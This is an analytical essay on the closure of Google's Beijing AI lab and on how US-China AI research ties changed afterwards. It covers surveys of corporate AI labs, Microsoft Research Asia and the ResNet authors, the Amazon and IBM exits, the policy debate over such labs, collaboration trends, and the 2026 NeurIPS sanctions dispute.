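Google may have lost interest in the lab once it had no prospect of returning to the Chinese market, but this too is an inference. The timing fits, since the company said publicly in July 2019 that it had ended Dragonfly. But the main reason for the lab seems to have been hiring, which did not depend on returning to the market. Trouble recruiting would explain the lab's end more directly, though without a headcount this remains a guess.

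IEEE Spectrum noted in 2019 that Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft also ran research centres in China, and suggested that Google had drawn more anger because it was warier of American military work. The general risks of research in China therefore do not explain why Google in particular withdrew. This rough comparison fits the political explanation, but it cannot rule out the commercial one, because Apple and Microsoft, unlike Google, had large businesses in China to protect.

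## After the closure: American AI labs and research ties with China

Google closed its Beijing lab before several other American companies cut back their AI research in China. In late 2019, Microsoft and IBM still did AI research there, and Amazon had opened a lab in Shanghai in 2018. By the end of 2025, IBM and Amazon had closed their labs in China, and Microsoft had moved some of its top engineers out of the country.

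### The Georgetown survey

*Mapping U.S. Multinationals' Global AI R&D Activity* (Heston and Zwetsloot 2020), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the most careful count of American companies' AI labs. It covers Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Heston and Zwetsloot compiled a list of labs from company websites and news reports, using each company's own definition of a lab, and checked it with company representatives. They found no public labs at Amazon, which had merged its AI researchers into product teams, or at Apple, which does not discuss its AI research. The other four companies had 62 labs as of October 2019. Of these, 42 were outside the United States, and 10 percent of the total, or about six, were in China.

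Google's Beijing lab was very probably one of the six. Labs outside North America and Europe did less basic research and more product development, but Heston and Zwetsloot name the Beijing lab as an exception. They also write that three of the four companies had labs in China. The one without a lab there was most likely Facebook, which China blocks. A Google representative told them in September 2020 that the company had stopped calling some of its sites "AI centers" and that groups doing the same work were now Google Research locations. Google might therefore have just renamed the Beijing lab, but that would contradict its later statement that it does no AI research in China.

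People kept quoting the 10 percent figure after it was out of date. Klon Kitchen and Bill Drexel, writing in Defense One, dated it to the end of 2020. *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, dates it to 2021. Google's lab had probably closed by then. The count was also too low in one respect, because it left out Amazon's lab in Shanghai.

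A count of labs doesn't show how large they are, so Heston and Zwetsloot also searched LinkedIn for employees who listed at least one of 46 AI skills. They found that 68 percent of the labs were abroad, but 68 percent of the AI staff were in the United States. The six companies together appeared to have fewer than 500 AI staff at lab sites in or near each of Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. These figures are probably too low, because few people in China use LinkedIn. Google had 23 of the 62 labs partly because it split its teams into many separate labs, including three in Montreal.

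Companies nearly always cited access to talent as a main reason for choosing a lab's location. A Microsoft representative told Heston and Zwetsloot that some recruits in China and India were "the exact same people we would normally be hiring in Redmond", but could no longer get American visas. Market access did not seem to be a leading motive for new AI labs, and companies seldom admitted to saving on salaries, though outside experts thought cost mattered. This supports the view that Google went to Beijing mainly to hire. However, the evidence comes mostly from the companies themselves, and hiring is the most respectable reason they could give.

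### Microsoft stayed

Microsoft Research Asia, founded in Beijing in 1998, was far more influential than Google's lab. In MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019), the analyst Matt Sheehan followed the people behind its best-known result, a 2015 paper on image recognition usually called ResNet. Neural networks process data in layers, and the paper showed researchers how to use many more layers, which improved performance on tasks from face recognition to speech. By July 2019 the paper had 25,256 citations, the most in any academic field over the previous five years. DeepMind used the technique in a later version of its Go program.

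All four authors had trained at Chinese universities, and by 2019 all four had left the lab. Kaiming He went to Facebook in California. Xiangyu Zhang and Jian Sun joined Megvii, a Chinese computer-vision company that the US government later put on a trade blacklist for its part in surveillance in Xinjiang. Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, a self-driving car company in Beijing. Other former staff of the lab included Alibaba's chief technology officer and Baidu's president.

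Critics of Google's lab had feared this sort of result. The lab is not known to have produced a comparable paper or comparable alumni, but it was open for only two years.

Sheehan thought that China's AI industry would have developed much later without Microsoft's lab. A Microsoft representative told Heston and Zwetsloot that China would be where it is now even without the lab. Sheehan is more convincing about the early years, when China had a reputation as a technological backwater and a lab of this quality was rare. He was much less sure what would have happened if Washington had forced Microsoft to close the lab in 2012. Two of the ResNet authors were already working together by then. They might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, joined the deep-learning institute that Baidu opened in 2013, or even ended up at a government or military lab that would not have published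 their work.

Microsoft has become less certain about China. When Google threatened to leave in 2010, Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer suggested that it was overreacting, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China, but AI boom helps it keep a window open* (2026). Microsoft has since debated internally whether to leave, because the political risks seemed to outweigh modest returns. It has closed several branch offices and joint ventures in the past five years, according to China Money Network's *Microsoft’s Strategic Dilemma in China Amid AI Innovations* (2026). But it decided to stay, partly to keep access to Chinese engineers and partly because Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Shein pay for its Azure cloud service when they expand abroad.

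Microsoft has stayed in China, but researchers have still left its operations there. *Microsoft’s Strategic Moves in China Amid Geopolitical Tensions* (China Money Network, 2026) describes how American export controls cut off the company's engineers in China from some of the newest technology, which led it to move some of its top people to other countries. Many others refused to go and took jobs at Chinese universities and technology companies instead. *Microsoft cuts hundreds of Azure cloud jobs in China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company was also cutting 200 to 400 cloud jobs in Beijing and Shanghai, its third round of cuts in China in two years. Those were not research jobs, and it is unclear how many scientists remain at Microsoft Research Asia.

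### IBM and Amazon left

IBM had done research in China for much longer than Google, but accounts of its exit differ. The Decoder's *AWS shuts its Shanghai AI lab as McKinsey bans generative AI projects* says IBM cut more than 1,000 research and development jobs across several Chinese cities in 2023, whereas ITIF says IBM closed its research and development in China in 2025. Neither source gives IBM's reasons.

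Amazon's case is better documented. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, opened an AI lab in Shanghai in 2018 and closed it in July 2025. Wang Minjie, a scientist who had spent six years there, wrote on social media that the lab had published more than 100 papers and built an open-source framework for running neural networks on graph data, which describes how things are connected. Wang said the framework had earned Amazon about $1 billion and blamed the closure on strategic adjustments amid tension between the US and China. Amazon said only that it was cutting roles in some cloud teams to optimise resources.

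The two explanations are compatible, since Amazon was laying people off around the world and still had to choose where. Both sources also have an interest in their own account. A departing scientist would rather blame geopolitics than the lab's performance, and a company with customers in both countries has good reason not to mention geopolitics. The revenue figure comes from Wang, but if it is even roughly right, saving money is a poor explanation for closing this lab in particular.

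Amazon's lab opened a few months after Google's, lasted more than three times as long and left behind papers and software that outsiders can find.

Google's exit was unusual when it happened. Research and development spending by American companies' affiliates in China rose from just over $3 billion in 2014 to nearly $7 billion in 2023, according to inflation-adjusted figures from ITIF that include Hong Kong. The figures cover every industry, so AI research may have fallen while the total rose, but they show no general withdrawal from research in China at the time. Companies that left later also faced restrictions introduced after Google closed its lab. Washington began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and The Decoder reports that tighter controls on chips and cloud services made it harder for researchers in China to work with foreign partners.

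### The dispute over American labs

In August 2021, soon after the US and its allies accused China of a huge hack of Microsoft's email software, Kitchen and Drexel argued for ending American AI research in China. They argued that the Chinese government can access the work of any lab in the country, partly because the law requires technology companies to hand over data and report any security flaws they find. They wrote that AI has both civilian and military uses and also helps hackers. American companies still held most of the valuable knowledge in advanced AI, so their Chinese labs were worth more to Beijing than their size suggested. Kitchen and Drexel's best example was work that Microsoft's lab published in 2018 with China's military-run National University of Defense Technology, which they said had clear uses in surveillance and censorship.

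Others have continued to criticize Microsoft. FDD (2024), a hawkish Washington think tank, cited Microsoft Research Asia in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee as a key example of American money funding research that ends up helping China. The report *Microsoft in China* calls the company's ties to the country a significant and poorly understood risk to national security.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, has argued in favor of such labs because they let American companies learn from Chinese innovation. ITIF makes a similar argument about American technology companies in general. It adds that a lab in Beijing gives some of China's top AI researchers a way into an American company and perhaps eventually out of China. By one 2022 estimate, China produced 47 percent of the world's top AI researchers, compared with 18 percent for the United States. ITIF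 concedes that American investment has helped train engineers who now compete with American companies.

The careers of the four researchers who wrote the ResNet paper support both sides. One moved to California, the route ITIF describes, while two joined a company that sells to the police. More recently, many of Microsoft's engineers in China have turned down the chance to move abroad, which suggests that fewer people now take that route.

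Kitchen and Drexel's claim about who holds the valuable knowledge is less accurate now than when they made it. Tsinghua University has since overtaken Google as the largest contributor to NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, and American start-ups build products on Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen. China therefore has less to gain from an American lab, and Americans have more to learn in China. But a company can download Qwen and learn from it without an office in Beijing. The case for a local lab therefore depends on contact with people and on unpublished know-how, which can flow in both directions.

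The joint work with the military university is a more specific problem, which a company could solve by refusing such partners. Kitchen and Drexel themselves proposed narrower measures. One would bar companies that work for the Chinese government from American government contracts. Another was a law requiring companies in China to give detailed assurances that the state could not exploit their staff, data and research. But no company could honestly promise that its former employees will never join Megvii, so a strict enough version of this law would amount to a ban.

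On balance, closing American labs in China would have held the country back most when researchers were scarce and those labs were training the first generation. By 2017, when Google arrived, Chinese companies were already opening AI labs in the United States, and by 2021 closing the American labs would have deprived China of much less.

### Joint papers after 2019

Company labs are only one of the ties between the two countries. Researchers also write papers together, study abroad and meet at conferences.

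Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that AI collaboration between China and the United States peaked in 2019, the year Google's lab probably closed. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports her finding and adds that the share of papers with authors from both countries has been falling in recent years.

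Joint work is still common. AlphaXiv, a company that helps people follow AI research, found that since 2018 researchers in the US and China have worked together more often than those in any other two countries. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that Microsoft shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers in that time, more than any other company, and Meta on at least 28. Google also published widely read papers with Chinese partners. These totals include the years before the peak, so they do not contradict the decline Zhang describes.

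### Where Chinese researchers work

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) revisited a sample of 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The ten were an influential group that included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models.

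The Hoover Institution (2026) found a very different pattern at DeepSeek, the Chinese company known for its open models. More than half of the 356 people who wrote its seven main papers had never had an affiliation outside China, and most of those who had trained in the United States had returned home. However, each study chose its people in a way that favours its result. Sheehan and Zhuang began with researchers who were already in America, while anyone who writes papers for DeepSeek has probably chosen to work in China.

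The larger change is that more younger researchers never leave China. In the 2019 sample, 37 percent of authors with a first degree from China were at Chinese institutions. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, citing The Economist's analysis of the 2025 conference, puts the share who remained in China at nearly 70 percent. City AM calls that more than double the 2019 figure, but it is slightly less than double 37 percent, so the two counts probably differ in method. Both show the share rising. America has kept most of the Chinese researchers it already had and is attracting a smaller share of the new ones.

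### New limits on both sides

Some of the newest restrictions come from scientific bodies and private companies. On 23 March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS published a handbook that linked to a broad US government database of sanctioned organisations, which implied that the conference would refuse papers from companies such as Huawei and Megvii. They reversed the rule four days later and apologised, saying they had meant to refer only to a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

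By then Chinese professional bodies had withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott. Even after the apology for the drafting mistake, the China Association for Science and Technology kept its decision not to count papers at the 2026 conference as academic achievements. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared it would look politically incorrect and hurt their careers.

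The US government has curbed private investment in Chinese AI start-ups and restricted some joint research, especially in advanced AI. Both governments have tightened their rules on moving data across borders, a change Constantin links to Microsoft's cloud cuts. In 2025 the consulting firm McKinsey barred its China practice from generative AI projects, even for foreign companies operating there. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who moved from the AI company Anthropic to Google, wrote that autumn that he had left partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat.

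Caution limits research ties at least as much as formal rules do. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who worked on the 2025 conference, said he had seen very few collaborations between the two countries, if any, and that people worried even about giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said it had become very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

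The closure of Google's lab cannot have caused much of this. The lab was too small to noticeably change the number of joint publications, and work on most papers published in 2019 had begun a year or more earlier. US policy and the pandemic are better explanations for the peak. The US government began restricting student visas in 2018 and prosecuted scholars of Chinese descent under the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. In early 2020 the pandemic stopped most travel.

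The closure did affect a much smaller group. After 2019, Tsinghua graduates who wanted to do AI research for Google had to leave China, and American visas were getting harder to get. Some probably went to Microsoft Research Asia or Amazon's Shanghai lab while those were hiring, and others to Chinese companies. Nobody seems to have traced where the Beijing lab's own researchers went.
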